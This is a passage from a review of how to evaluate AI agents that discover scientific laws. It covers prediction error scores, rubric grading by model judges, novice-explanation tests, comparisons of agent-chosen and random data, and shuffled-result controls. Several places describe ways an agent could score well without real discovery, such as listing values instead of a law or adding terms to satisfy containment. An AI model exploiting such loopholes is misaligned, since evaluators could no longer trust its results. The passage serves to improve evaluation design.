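The most direct test is to run the agent's law on cases it never observed. The usual score is the normalised mean squared error:

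nMSE = mean of (prediction − truth)² / variance of the true values

The score is 0 for a perfect law and 1 for always guessing the average. Wiemann and colleagues apply this score to particle positions and require it to be below 0.1.

The choice of cases matters a great deal. In the invented world where the pull is 12q / d^1.5, an agent that stopped early might submit the exponential 12q × 0.35^(d − 1). This is how that wrong law would score with q = 1:

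| Distances tested | Measure | Score of the wrong law |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 and 4 | nMSE | 0.02 |
| 3, 4 and 5 | nMSE | 3.1 |
| 1, 2, 3 and 4 | nMSLE | 0.22 |

The wrong law easily passes the first test. The true pull is 12 at d = 1 but only 1.5 at d = 4, so the variance is large and errors of up to 1 at the longer distances hardly count. The last row uses a logarithmic version that gives small values more weight:

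nMSLE = mean of [log(1 + prediction) − log(1 + truth)]² / variance of log(1 + truth)

*Bayesian Model Discovery with Language Models* (Yuh, Park and colleagues, 2026) uses this measure for enzyme reactions and NewtonBench. Zheng and colleagues use the square root of the numerator, without dividing by the variance.

A prediction test can also fail an agent that found the right law. In the DiscoverPhysics world with a plain inverse-square attraction, GPT-5.5 identified the correct force in four of five runs but still failed, because one held-out particle flies straight through the source. The force grows without limit near the source, so the simulator softens it slightly at very short range. One of GPT-5.5's programs had no softening and sent the particle to x = −252. An evaluator could avoid this by leaving out head-on collisions or by running the agent's force law inside the original simulator.

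Before the test, Wiemann and colleagues refit up to five adjustable numbers in the agent's law to the data it collected. This stops a small error in a constant from ruining a good law, but it can also make a law worse. In the Yukawa world, Claude Opus 4.7 once had the right form but hard-coded the overall strength of the force. To compensate, the fitting program changed the only adjustable number, the rate at which the force fades, from 0.5 to 0.275.

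BoxingGym uses a different scale:

standardised error = (ε − ε₀) / σ₀

Here ε is the agent's error on a case, and ε₀ is the error from guessing the average result. Gandhi and colleagues calculate that average and the variance σ₀ from randomly drawn experiments and hidden quantities. A negative score therefore means the agent did better than guessing the average. Suppose the average is 10, the variance is 4, the truth is 13 and the agent predicts 12. With squared errors it scores (1 − 9) / 4 = −2, and an exact prediction would score −2.25. If the truth were 10.5, an exact prediction would score only −0.06. Because the best possible score depends on the test cases, GPT-4o's scores of −1.06 on infections and −0.08 on the length of dugongs don't mean it predicted infections better.

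Evaluators also need a rule for runs that never produce a working law. Yuh and colleagues left such runs out of their average errors. Their BoxingGym average for LLM-AutoSciLab, a rival agent that fits equations proposed by a language model, covers only eight of 15 runs, while the average for their own agent covers all 15. The two averages therefore cover different sets of tasks.

### Comparing equations

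NewtonBench ignores the values of constants, so its rule would accept 3q / d^1.5 as correct in the invented world, although the formula's predictions are only a quarter of the true values. A checker that requires exact exponents would reject 12q / d^1.49, even though that formula is within 2% of the truth at every distance the agent can test.

Yuh and colleagues separate two kinds of success. *Strict recovery* means that the agent's formula, with its constants left free, describes the same set of curves as the true law. The formulas ax / (b + x) and x / (θ₁ + θ₂x) count as the same, because setting θ₁ = b/a and θ₂ = 1/a turns one into the other. *Containment* also accepts a broader formula that includes the true law as a special case. For example, a quadratic contains a straight line because the coefficient of its squared term can be zero.

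On NewtonBench, LLM-AutoSciLab often chose formulas that contained the true law but never achieved strict recovery. Such an agent may predict well without noticing that some terms in its formula have no effect. Containment is a poor measure by itself because an agent can improve its chances of including the true law just by adding terms.

### Recovering a graph or network

If the answer is a causal graph or a reaction network, the evaluator can count the correct links. *Precision* is the share of the agent's links that are real, and *recall* is the share of the real links that it found. A common way to combine them is

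F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose A turns into B, B into C and C back into A, and the builder deletes the last reaction before giving the network to the agent. An agent that returns the incomplete network unchanged has a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.67, so its F1 is 0.8 even though it found nothing. The evaluator should therefore grade only the missing part.

Counting links also doesn't measure their strength. An agent gets full marks for the right reactions even if its rates are wrong by a factor of a hundred. If A affects C only through B, an agent that draws an arrow from A to C gets no credit for it, even though the agent is right that changing A will change C. To find the mistake, the agent would have to change A while holding B fixed.

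### Grading an explanation with a rubric

In DiscoverPhysics, Claude Opus 4.6 marks the written explanations from 0 to 10. Wiemann and colleagues published the rubric for the Yukawa world, where the force fades over a "screening length" of 2. The agent can set two properties: p₁, the strength of the source, and p₂, the inertia of the moving particle. This is a shortened version:

| Score | What the explanation must contain |
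|---|---|
| 10 | Exponential fading, a screening length of roughly 1 to 4, and the correct roles of p₁ and p₂ |
| 7–9 | Fading at long range, but with a poor or missing length, or with p₁ and p₂ confused |
| 4–6 | A steady attraction, but treated as an ordinary power law or with no scale for the fading |
| 1–3 | The wrong kind of law, or no suppression at long range |
| 0 | Nothing relevant |

For example, an agent might write, "Particle 1 attracts particle 2 with a force that dies away exponentially over a distance of about 6. Doubling p₁ doubles the force, and p₂ acts as inertia." This explanation has the right kind of law and the right roles for p₁ and p₂, but its screening length is too long, so it belongs in the 7–9 band. The pass mark is 9, so the agent passes only with the top score in that band, and the rubric doesn't specify whether this explanation should get an 8 or a 9.

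The second explanation is a real one, from DeepSeek-R1. It describes an attraction proportional to p₁/p₂ and inversely proportional to distance to the power 1.5. It fits the 4–6 band because it is a power law that misses the screening, but it also fits the 1–3 band because it has no exponential suppression at long range. Claude Opus 4.6 gave it 3. The agent fails either way, but a different reading of the rubric could have doubled its score, and such differences affect the averages used to compare models.

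This kind of grading usefully lets an agent earn full marks without giving the textbook name. In the Hubble flow world, Claude Opus 4.7 got 10 for describing a push away from the centre that grows in proportion to distance, though it never mentioned Hubble.

But the rubric covers only the text, and an explanation can be right while the submitted law is wrong. Claude Opus 4.7 failed the prediction test in 30 runs on the published worlds, and Wiemann and colleagues attribute five of those failures mainly to code that didn't match the agent's own reasoning.

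### Explaining the law to a novice

Gandhi and colleagues test explanations without a rubric. After ten experiments, the agent, which they call the scientist, writes an explanation of limited length. A second model, the novice (always GPT-4o), reads it and has to predict results without running any experiments.

They report that novices predict worse than scientists. These are some of the standardised errors when GPT-4o played both roles and knew the setting:

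| Environment | GPT-4o before any experiments | Scientist after ten experiments | Novice with the explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peregrine numbers | 1.95 | −0.57 | −0.65 |
| Infection | 0.54 | −1.06 | −1.08 |
| Predators and prey | 0.38 | −0.31 | −0.01 |
| Moral dilemmas | 0.40 | 0.36 | 0.68 |
| Delayed rewards | 0.32 | 0.87 | 0.79 |

The novice had the larger error in six of the ten environments. The gap was more than twice its standard error only in the predator-prey and moral-dilemma environments, so the evidence for a general gap is weak.

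More worryingly, in five of the ten environments, the novice with an explanation did no better than GPT-4o had done before any experiments. Either the explanation was useless or misleading, or the novice couldn't apply it. Evaluators who use this test should always include a novice that gets no explanation, because otherwise they can't tell how much the explanation helped.

An agent can score well on this test without finding a law. In the invented world, it could write that the pull is 12q at distance 1, 4.2q at 2, 2.3q at 3, 1.5q at 4 and 1.1q at 5, and a novice could predict well by interpolating between these values. A strict length limit helps only if there are too many cases to list. An agent can also score badly after explaining the correct formula, if the novice gets the arithmetic wrong.

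### When prediction and explanation disagree

GPT-5.5 had the lowest average prediction error in DiscoverPhysics, at 0.002, compared with 0.01 for Claude Opus 4.7. But Claude Opus 4.7 had the highest explanation score, narrowly ahead of GPT-5.5. Wiemann and colleagues interpret this to mean that GPT-5.5 tends to fit the data without necessarily understanding it.

GPT-5.5's predictions were clearly more accurate than Claude Opus 4.7's, by a factor of about five, but its explanations were no better. This is good evidence that the two measures capture different things. It is not evidence that Claude Opus 4.7 explains better, because the explanation scores are only 0.02 apart and each has a standard error of 0.03.

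Explanation and prediction scores disagree more for weaker models. GPT-5.4 scored 0.29 for explanation, twice the score of the small open model gpt-oss-20b, but its prediction error was 6.7, compared with 0.7. An error above 1 is worse than guessing the average position. A partly correct law can still predict that particles fly far away, while a law that predicts very little movement is rarely so far off.

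The prediction and explanation measures give different results, so it makes sense to require a pass on both, as DiscoverPhysics does. On the 11 published worlds, GPT-5.5 met the prediction requirement in 35 of 55 runs and Claude Opus 4.7 in 25. Across all 22 worlds, however, Claude Opus 4.7 passed more often than GPT-5.5 when both requirements applied. Wiemann and colleagues acknowledge that the pass marks of 0.1 and 0.9 are somewhat arbitrary, and they also publish the average scores.

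### How reliable are model judges?

The best data on how well model judges agree with people comes from NewtonBench, where the judge only has to decide whether two formulas are equivalent. Zheng and colleagues compared four models' judgments with human labels on 120 pairs of equations.

The weakest judge, Nemotron-nano-8b, matched the human labels on 100 pairs, and gpt-oss-20b matched them on 109. Nemotron-ultra-253b and GPT-4.1 tied for the most matches, with 118 each.

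The judge was Nemotron-ultra-253b, which had an error rate of 1.7%. That is low enough to rank strong agents but could distort the scores of weak ones. If an agent is right 5% of the time and the judge wrongly accepts 1.7% of its other answers, the agent's measured accuracy rises to 6.6%, which is about a third too high.

Marking an explanation against a rubric takes more judgement, and Wiemann and colleagues report no comparison with human graders. They acknowledge that they used only one judge and that it comes from the same model family as one of the two leading agents. As a check, they note that the judge gave GPT-5.5 higher explanation scores at the three smaller budgets, which would be unlikely if it favoured Claude.

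This makes a large bias unlikely but doesn't rule out a small one. If the judge added 0.03 to the score of every Claude explanation, GPT-5.5 would still come out ahead wherever its real lead was larger than that, and 0.03 is more than the final gap between the two models. Wiemann and colleagues also cite GPT-5.5's lower prediction error as reassurance, but a program calculates that error, so it doesn't show whether the judge is biased.

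In a better check, at least two people would grade a sample of explanations without knowing which model wrote them. The sample should include many explanations close to the pass mark, where a disagreement changes the result. If the graders disagree with each other, the rubric needs work before anyone concludes that the judge is at fault. Narrow yes-or-no questions, like those on DiscoveryWorld's scorecard, should leave less room for disagreement than score bands such as 7–9.

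An evaluator can score formulas without a model judge. Yuh and colleagues use a program that rearranges the agent's formula and the true one and checks them numerically. Cases the program can't settle count as failures of strict recovery, so the published rates may be slightly too low.

### Judging the experiments from the answer

Data from Yuh and colleagues suggest that a correct law is not a reliable sign that the agent ran good experiments. In each of 217 runs across four benchmarks, they collected the results of 20 randomly chosen experiments. Claude Opus 5.5 proposed 11 possible laws after seeing the first ten results, and the researchers added the true one. The model then had to choose from the 12 using all 20 results.

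It picked the right law in 172 runs (79%), including 89 of the 90 runs on enzyme reactions, even though no agent chose any of the experiments. The task was easier than real discovery because the true law was always on the list. But an agent that thinks of the right law can often confirm it with whatever data it has, so its success is weak evidence that it chose its experiments well.

The same study shows why a wrong law is weak evidence of bad experiments. In the BoxingGym environments, Claude Opus 5.5 chose correctly in only five of 27 runs. A numerical procedure that calculated how well each law explained the data chose correctly in 17, using the same results and the same 12 laws. In at least 12 of the model's 22 failures, then, the experiments had provided enough information and the model drew the wrong conclusion from them. (The procedure isn't always better. On NewtonBench it was right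 in 55 of 70 runs, and the model in 63.)

Scoring only the final answers would have given the model a high score on enzyme reactions and a low one on BoxingGym, and neither score would have reflected skill at choosing experiments. Measuring regret avoids this problem by grading the experiments directly. Another option is to keep the agent the same and change who chooses its data.

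## Comparing data the agent chose with data it was given

Suppose an agent solves 12 of 20 worlds when it chooses its own experiments, but only 7 when the evaluator picks them at random in the same worlds. The same agent analysed the data both times, so its choices seem to explain the five extra worlds. This comparison is the most direct test of experiment selection, but a gap like this can have other causes, and with only 20 worlds it could be luck.

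### Four ways to supply the data

| Condition | Who chooses the experiments | What it helps to measure |
|---|---|---|
| Active | The agent, round by round | Performance on the whole task |
| Random | A program that ignores earlier results | How much the agent gains from its own choices |
| Yoked | Another run, which passes on its experiments and results | How well different agents use the same data |
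| Near-optimal | A program that picks the designs with the highest expected information gain (EIG) | How much better experiments would help |

In the random, yoked and near-optimal conditions, the agent is given data instead of choosing it. Everything else should stay the same, including the hidden law and its constants, the noise level, the analysis tools, the held-out test and the amount of data. An agent that stops after 12 of a possible 100 experiments should get 12 in the random condition, because giving it all 100 would favour the random data.

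The near-optimal condition shows how much an agent could gain over random data by choosing its data well. If an agent solves 35% of worlds with random data, 60% with data it chose and 75% with near-optimal data, its choices achieved 25 of the 40 percentage points available. If near-optimal data raised its score only to 38%, the worlds would be a poor test of how well that agent chooses data. If the agent has to discover the form of the law, the program that picks the near-optimal experiments should treat that form as unknown too.

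In the yoked condition, the evaluator should give the second agent the recorded results instead of rerunning the experiments. Yuh and colleagues note that a repeated experiment gets fresh noise in BoxingGym and DiscoverPhysics, so a rerun would give the second agent different data.

Psychologists use yoked conditions, in which one learner receives the data another chose, to study how people learn. With language models, an evaluator can also give the experiments an agent chose to a fresh copy of that agent, which is impossible with people. The data and the model are then the same in both runs. If the original agent does better, its advantage came from taking part in the investigation, for example from remembering why it ran each experiment.

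### Comparisons that change more than the choice

Some evaluations that compare active and passive agents also give them different kinds of data. *Active Causal Discovery Benchmark* (2026) tests GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 with observations alone and with the option to intervene. If A and B rise and fall together, observations alone may not show which causes the other. Setting A to a new value and watching B can show this, even if the agent picked A at random. A performance gap between the two conditions therefore combines the value of interventions with the value of choosing them well. To measure only the value of choosing well, an evaluation would need to give the passive agent randomly picked interventions too.

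*CausaLab* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) varies the mix of data in worlds with a hidden causal graph. Agents recovered the graph more faithfully when they combined observations with interventions. Even strong agents had difficulty with interventions alone, so more control over the experiments doesn't automatically lead to better results.

*ACED* (Chen, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) gives an agent 15 experiments to find out why a production system, such as a greenhouse or a bioreactor, is underperforming. The agent can adjust about 25 controls and must recommend a fix, which the evaluator tests on the hidden model. A baseline program that tries random controls and doses, then draws its own conclusions, finds a working fix in about 13% of worlds, compared with about 53% for GPT-6 Astra. Random trial and error therefore can't solve most of the worlds. But the program and GPT-6 Astra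 also interpret results differently, so the 40-point gap can't all be attributed to better choices of experiments. *ACED* doesn't include a test of GPT-6 Astra analysing 15 random experiments, which would help separate the two skills.

### The random mode in DiscoverPhysics

DiscoverPhysics compares agents that choose their own experiments with agents that are given data. In its random mode, a program draws the particles' starting conditions from a uniform grid in each round. The agent sees the resulting trajectories and proposes laws as usual. Wiemann and colleagues say that any difference in performance between the two modes can be attributed to the agent's choice of experiments.

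Wiemann and colleagues ran Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 in both modes at all four round budgets. Both models did better with their own experiments, and the gap widened as the number of rounds grew. The gaps appear only in a bar chart, so their exact sizes are hard to tell. Wiemann and colleagues conclude that Claude Opus 4.7 used its experiments more wisely than GPT-5.5 and learned more from new data. The open-source models did about equally well in both modes, which they take as a sign that these models don't make meaningful use of their experiments.

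How much control the agent loses in the random mode depends on the world. In the Yukawa world, an experiment specifies a starting position and velocity, a source strength, an inertia and a list of measurement times. In the Dark matter world, the agent sets only the positions, velocities and measurement times of five probes. Wiemann and colleagues say in one place that the starting conditions are random and in another that the positions are, so anyone using this mode should check whether the agent or the random mode sets the charges and the measurement times.

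If the agent still sets the measurement times, the random condition is only partly passive. Random positions wouldn't have prevented Claude Opus 4.7's failure in the Oscillator world, where it took readings over periods that were too short, and an agent that chose good times would keep most of its advantage in the random condition. A small gap between the two conditions in that world would therefore be weak evidence that the agent's choices didn't matter.

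A separate analysis of failed runs seems to contradict the finding that Claude Opus 4.7 chose better experiments. On the 11 published worlds, the analysis attributed eight of Claude Opus 4.7's 30 failures mainly to experiments that didn't distinguish between hypotheses, but only one of GPT-5.5's 20.

Both results can be right. The comparison with random data also includes successful runs, and an agent can choose data much better than chance and still make serious mistakes. The analysis also gave each failure a single main cause. If GPT-5.5 never proposed the right kind of law, the failure counted as a lack of hypotheses even if the experiments were also poor. Claude Opus 4.7 classified the failures, so the counts need independent confirmation.

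### Why the gap can mislead

An agent that analyses data badly will show little or no gap, however well it chooses its experiments. Three of the six open-source models in DiscoverPhysics never passed a world with their own experiments, so random data couldn't lower their pass rates. The best of the six, Qwen3.5, passed 4.5% of the time on a single attempt, so its rate could fall by at most 4.5 points. Explanation scores leave more room for a difference, but the highest among these models was only 0.33. The open-source models may have chosen poor experiments, failed to learn from good ones, or both.

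The gap can also disappear when the task is too easy. In CausaLab's six-variable worlds, GPT-5.2 gave the right answer 92% of the time from observations alone, so choosing experiments could have added at most eight points. Its F1 for recovering the causal graph was only 0.471, which left much more room for improvement. An evaluator who looked only at the answers might wrongly conclude that experiments hardly matter in these worlds.

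The size of the budget also affects the comparison. Yuh and colleagues tested four ways of choosing experiments, including random choice, and analysed the results with the same numerical procedure each time. Their preferred method maximises the expected information gain about both the form of the law and its constants. On enzyme reactions, it kept a clear lead through much of the later part of the budget. On ForceBench, their name for DiscoverPhysics, it reduced the error much faster at intermediate budgets, but the other methods eventually came close to matching it, so a comparison made only at the end would have missed most of the benefit.

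Wiemann and colleagues found a gap that widened with more rounds, whereas Yuh and colleagues found one that narrowed. This may be because Yuh and colleagues told their agents that the relevant inputs were separation, elapsed time and inertia. Enough random experiments will cover three known inputs fairly well. But when an agent has to realise that a world contains invisible bodies, extra random data may help less than a deliberate search. The two studies also used different analysts, so this explanation is only a guess.

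The size of the gap also depends on how good the random experiments are. Suppose the starting positions are drawn at random from a square 20 units wide with the source in the middle. In the Yukawa world, exponential fading removes roughly 86% of the force at a distance of 4, on top of the ordinary weakening with distance. Only about one in eight random positions is closer than that, so most probes provide very little information. An agent could do better than random placement just by putting its probes near the source.

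A fixed plan that places probes at distances of 0.5, 1, 2, 4 and 8 would also beat the grid, without using any results. Evaluators should therefore include a sensible fixed plan as another passive condition. An agent can beat the grid just by knowing roughly where to look, so beating the fixed plan is better evidence that it is learning from its results.

### Data that suits the agent that chose it

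An agent chooses experiments to answer its own questions, so the results may not help someone with different questions. In the invented world where the pull is 12q / d^1.5, the agent's last reading, 7.6 at q = 5 and d = 4, ruled out the only other hypothesis it was seriously considering.

Suppose a second agent receives the same four results but suspects that a strong source pulls less than its setting suggests. It can't rule out a law in which the pull falls as 1/d^1.33 and a source at full strength loses 20% of its pull. This law also predicts 7.6 for the last experiment. At distance 2 it predicts 4.8, which differs from the reading of 4.3 by only about one and a half times the noise. A measurement at q = 5 and d = 1 would distinguish the two laws, which predict 60 and 48, but the first agent had no reason to make it.

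The second agent may therefore do worse than the first even if it reasons equally well. For the same reason, part of the gap between an agent's results with its own data and with random data comes from the match between its experiments and its hypotheses. Testing one's own ideas is part of experimental skill, so the evaluator shouldn't try to remove this effect. But the effect doesn't show that the experiments would be useful to anyone else.

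### How the agent receives the data

An agent that chooses its experiments sees the results a few at a time and may have forgotten the early ones by the end. A passive agent that gets all the data in one table doesn't have this problem. Chen and colleagues measured how large this effect can be. In ACED's normal setting, the agent sees only its latest result and its own notes from the previous turn, although it can still run code on the stored data.

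When Chen and colleagues gave agents the full conversation history, GPT-6 Astra found a working fix and correctly explained the cause in 56% of worlds, up from 41%. Qwen3.8-27B's share rose from 4% to 19%, while the shares for GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Haiku 5.5 didn't change. A passive condition that presents all the data at once could therefore make some agents look as if they choose data badly when they only have trouble keeping track of their results. DiscoverPhysics avoids most of this problem because its random mode also delivers results round by round.

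Choosing where to place a probe also makes an agent consider which laws are still possible, and this may help it even if the experiment is no better than a random one. Wiemann and colleagues didn't analyse performance by the amount of reasoning because exact figures for OpenAI's models were unavailable. An evaluator could reduce the difference in reasoning between the two conditions by telling the agent in the random condition that the world will run a random experiment, then asking it to write down the one it would have run.

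### Letting every agent analyse every other agent's data

A full grid of collectors and analysts separates the two skills better than a single gap does. Each agent collects data in every world, and then every agent analyses every set of data. These invented results show the percentage of 20 worlds solved by two agents, A and B:

| Data collected by | Analysed by A | Analysed by B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
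| Agent A | 50 | 20 | 35 |
| Agent B | 70 | 40 | 55 |
| Random program | 45 | 15 | 30 |
| Near-optimal program | 80 | 50 | 65 |

On an ordinary test, where each agent analyses its own data, A beats B by 50% to 40%. The grid shows that A scores 30 points higher than B when both analyse the same data, whoever collected it, but that both agents score 20 points higher on B's data than on A's. A's experiments are only slightly better than random ones. If B ran the experiments and A interpreted the results, they would solve 70% of the worlds, more than any other pairing.

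The grid can also reveal whether data suits the agent that chose it:

own-data advantage = [(A with A's data + B with B's data) − (A with B's data + B with A's data)] / 2

Here the result is [(50 + 40) − (70 + 20)] / 2 = 0, so neither agent gets a special benefit from its own data. If A had solved 60% with its own data and B 50% with its own, the advantage would have been 10 points. For this calculation, a fresh copy of each agent should analyse that agent's own data, so that no analyst remembers choosing the experiments.

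A very weak analyst is no more useful in a grid than in a simple comparison. If a third agent solved 5% of the worlds whichever agent's data it used, its scores wouldn't show which data was better. Its own experiments could still be excellent, and the evaluator could check by giving their data to A. The same approach would help explain the results for open-source models in DiscoverPhysics. If Claude Opus 4.7 did well with the data from Qwen3.5's experiments, Qwen3.5's main weakness would be analysis.

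The grid takes a lot of computation. Five agents with five runs each in 22 worlds would need 550 runs to collect the data and 2,750 to analyse it. A smaller version gives every agent's data to one strong analyst and has every agent analyse one shared set of data, which takes 1,100 analysis runs. But this version can't measure the own-data advantage, and the strong analyst may happen to do better with the kind of data that one agent collects.

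In their test with 12 candidate laws, Yuh and colleagues ran part of a grid by having four analysts work on the same random experiments. The table shows the analysts' prediction errors, averaged over four benchmarks, relative to direct prediction by Claude Opus 5.5.

| How the analyst works | Relative error |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 predicts directly from the data | 1 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 picks a law and sets its constants | 0.61 |
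| Claude Opus 5.5 picks a law and a program fits the constants | 0.37 |
| A program picks the law and fits the constants | 0.21 |

Better analysis reduced the error nearly fivefold with no new experiments. An evaluator comparing two complete agents with errors this far apart might easily have attributed the difference to better experiments.

Murphy ran another part of the grid on enzyme reactions. A language model predicted the rates of new reactions either from experiments it had chosen or from those chosen by his Model Discovery Agent. His agent needed far fewer experiments to predict well, even when the language model was given the agent's data. At least the part of the agent's advantage that remained when both had the same data must come from analysis.

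He made a similar comparison on simulated nerve cells, using four versions of his agent's numerical procedure to analyse the same experiments and candidate models. For one cell, a version that allowed for random behaviour in the cell had an error of 0.38 after ten experiments, while one that ignored it had an error of 7.41. The comparison may slightly favour versions that allow for randomness, because one of them chose the experiments. Repeating it with experiments chosen by a version that ignores randomness would show whether this mattered.

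### How many runs the comparison needs

The agent in the opening example solved 12 of 20 worlds (60%) with its own data and seven (35%) with random data, a difference of 25 percentage points. If the evaluator treats the runs as independent, the standard error of this difference is

√(0.60 × 0.40 / 20 + 0.35 × 0.65 / 20) = 0.153

A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimate, so it runs from about −5 to 55 points. The agent's choices might have helped a lot or done slight harm.

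The evaluator can do better by pairing the runs. Each pair uses the same world and the same random seed for its constants and held-out cases, so a hard world is equally hard in both conditions. The precision then depends on how many worlds the agent solved in only one condition. If it solved b worlds only with its own data and c worlds only with random data, out of n worlds, the standard error is

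√(b + c − (b − c)² / n) / n

The same totals of 12 and 7 can come from very different patterns:

| | Pattern 1 | Pattern 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Solved in both conditions | 7 | 4 |
| Solved only with its own data | 5 | 8 |
| Solved only with random data | 0 | 3 |
| Solved in neither | 8 | 5 |
| 95% interval for the difference | 6 to 44 points | −6 to 56 points |
| p-value from exact McNemar test | 0.06 | 0.23 |

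In pattern 1, the agent never did worse with data it chose than with data it was given, and pairing makes the interval much narrower. In pattern 2, the results in the two conditions are barely related, so pairing doesn't help.

The exact McNemar test, which Chen and colleagues use for their paired comparisons, counts only the worlds where the two conditions gave different results. Its p-value is the probability that a fair coin would give a split at least as uneven. For five heads or five tails in a row, that is 1 in 16, or 0.06. The interval for pattern 1 excludes zero, but it relies on an approximation that is poor when only five worlds differ. Even the most favourable pattern is therefore only suggestive. With 40 worlds and the same proportions, the p-values would be 0.002 and 0.05.

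Pairing doesn't remove the agent's own randomness. Chen and colleagues ran GPT-6.1 Sol three times on the same 54 worlds under the same conditions, and it succeeded in 43%, 22% and 31% of them. A 21-point gap between active and random data could therefore appear even if the source of the data made no difference.

Several runs per world in each condition reduce this problem. The evaluator should first average the runs within each world. If an agent solves a world in four of five runs with its own data and in two of five with random data, the difference for that world is 0.4. The evaluator should then compute the interval from the spread of these differences across worlds. Treating five runs in each of 20 worlds as 100 independent results would make the interval too narrow, because runs in the same world tend to succeed or fail together. If the agent's choices help a lot in some worlds and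 hurt in others, only more worlds will make the average reliable.

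## Testing whether results change the agent's next experiment

An agent that knows its subject well can beat randomly chosen experiments by working through a fixed list of sensible ones, without learning anything from the results. To test whether the agent is learning, an evaluator can interfere with the results it sees while keeping the agent and the task the same.

The evaluator can shuffle the results, so that each experiment gets the result of another, or withhold them, so that the agent knows only which experiments it has already run. If the agent's later choices are no worse than when it sees the real results, it wasn't using them.

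Suppose an agent is looking for useful genes in two families, A and B, that seem equally promising. Half of the genes in A are useful, and none in B are. The agent tests four genes from each family and then chooses eight more. If it sees the true results, it can choose all eight from A and find about four useful genes. Without results, it has no reason to prefer A, so it splits its choices evenly and finds about two. Shuffled results also lead to about two on average, because they favor A and B equally often. (If the agent had good reason to prefer A from the start, shuffled results could make it find fewer useful genes by leading it to choose from B.) An agent that ignores results finds about two in all three conditions.

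Most of the evidence comes from real searches of this kind, in which an agent looks for *hits*, genes that affect cells in a particular way when researchers alter them. The agent runs each "experiment" by looking up the result in a finished dataset. It doesn't have to state a law at the end, so the number of hits directly measures how well it chose its experiments.

### The 2025 study that found no effect

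*BioDiscoveryAgent* (Roohani, Lee and colleagues, 2024) described a language-model agent that chooses which genes to test. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the agent did 21% better on average than Bayesian optimisation methods, which fit a statistical model to the results so far and use it to choose the next experiments. The agent's prompt included all earlier results, which suggested that the agent learned from them.

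In *LLMs for Bayesian Optimization in Scientific Domains*, Gupta, Hartford and Liu (2025) tested this assumption on five datasets, each with more than 18,000 genes and 654 to 943 hits. The agent chose 128 genes in each of five rounds. In the control condition, the researchers shuffled both the measured values and the hit labels. The table shows the average number of hits over five runs.

| Dataset | Claude 3.5 Sonnet: true / shuffled | Llama-3.1-8B: true / shuffled | Qwen-2-7B: true / shuffled | Random choice |
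|---|---|---|---|---|
| IL2 | 59.4 / 57.6 | 39.4 / 37.0 | 33.2 / 29.0 | 23.8 |
| IFNG | 78.8 / 79.4 | 44.0 / 51.0 | 26.2 / 32.4 | 26.0 |
| Carnevale | 43.8 / 42.0 | 32.4 / 31.6 | 27.2 / 29.0 | 35.0 |
| Sanchez | 31.6 / 33.8 | 23.2 / 30.8 | 26.4 / 24.2 | 32.2 |
| Sanchez Down | 51.8 / 57.6 | 43.6 / 45.0 | 26.0 / 35.4 | 34.6 |
| Average | 53.1 / 54.1 | 36.5 / 39.1 | 27.8 / 30.0 | 30.3 |

The agents found more hits with true results in only six of the 15 comparisons. Qwen-2-7B did no better than random choice, so it apparently lacked both useful information about the genes and the ability to learn. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's result is more informative. It found about 1.8 times as many hits as random choice, so it clearly had some information about the genes, but seeing the true results did not help it find more. The table gives no measure of spread, so a small benefit could have gone unnoticed.

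Gupta and colleagues also checked whether the results contained useful information. They ran two classical methods, Linear UCB and a Gaussian process, which predict a gene's result from those of similar genes. Both methods represented each gene by the numbers that the language model uses to represent the gene's name. They therefore started from that model's knowledge of the genes, so any advantage should have come from better use of the results.

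On IL2, the Gaussian process found 147.8 hits, compared with 39.4 for the Llama agent. At least one of the two classical methods beat the Llama agent on four of the five datasets and the Qwen agent on all five. Gupta and colleagues' claim that classical methods consistently did better is too strong, because it depends on picking the better method for each dataset afterwards. The Gaussian process alone beat the Llama agent on only two datasets. Its scores are also identical in the Llama and Qwen comparisons, although it was supposed to represent the genes differently in each, so one set of scores may be an error. In a separate comparison, Linear UCB beat the Claude 3.5 Sonnet agent with a gene-search tool on all four datasets for which both have scores.

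The study is good evidence that these three models made little or no use of results when choosing genes. Gupta and colleagues draw a conclusion about current language models in general, which three models and one kind of task can't support. They also studied searches for molecules but didn't run the shuffling test there.

### Newer models that respond to results

In *Can AI Scientist Agents Learn from Lab-in-the-Loop Feedback?*, Wainrib, Bodinier and colleagues (2026) reached the opposite conclusion. They used data from Cell Painting, a method that stains parts of cells with fluorescent dyes and measures thousands of features in the images. For each of ten features, the agent looked for genes whose knockout significantly changed that feature. It could test 100 of about 8,000 genes in each of ten rounds. They ran each condition ten times per feature.

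| What the agent saw | Hits, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Hits, Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| No results | 20.1 | 20.4 |
| Shuffled results | Not tested | 18.4 |
| True results | 21.8 | 29.3 |
| True results, more image data and a running list of hypotheses | Not tested | 31.4 |

Random choice found 11.0 hits. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did better with true results than with shuffled ones on all ten features, which would happen about once in 500 times if the results made no difference. Wainrib and colleagues report a gain of 13.0 hits over shuffled results, but this compares the agent that kept a list of hypotheses with a simpler agent given shuffled results. The gain is 10.9 hits when the same type of agent is used in both conditions.

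Some of this gain may come from hints in the prompt rather than the model's own analysis. Related genes often have names that begin with the same letters, and a program added the most common prefixes among the hits to the agent's prompt. If the prompt lists "ATP6" as a common prefix, for example, part of the analysis is already done. None of the conditions gave the agent true results without these hints.

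Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the same hints but gained only 1.7 hits from true results, which wasn't statistically significant. About 45% of the genes it proposed were real but not in the library it had to choose from, and a program replaced them with random ones. This share rose from zero in the first round to about 60% by the sixth. The model may have drawn sensible conclusions from the results but failed to act on them. As Wainrib and colleagues acknowledge, the two models also differ in other ways, so fewer invalid choices may not explain the whole improvement.

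*Biology-in-the-loop* (Edwards, De Brouwer and colleagues, 2026) withheld results instead of shuffling them. It used 20 CRISPR screens, in which gene-editing tools switch off thousands of genes or increase their activity. The agent again chose 100 genes in each of ten rounds. In the control condition, its prompt listed the genes it had tested but not which were hits.

In one of their example prompts, the first round of a search for genes that protect cancer cells from a drug found 12 hits among 99 genes, and none of the eight tested genes with names starting with "COQ" was a hit. An agent that sees the labels has good reason to drop that family, while an agent that doesn't see them knows only that it shouldn't repeat those eight genes.

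The scores below are the number of hits divided by the number expected from random choice, with a penalty for missing or invalid genes.

| Model | With hit labels | Without hit labels | Gain from labels |
|---|---|---|---|
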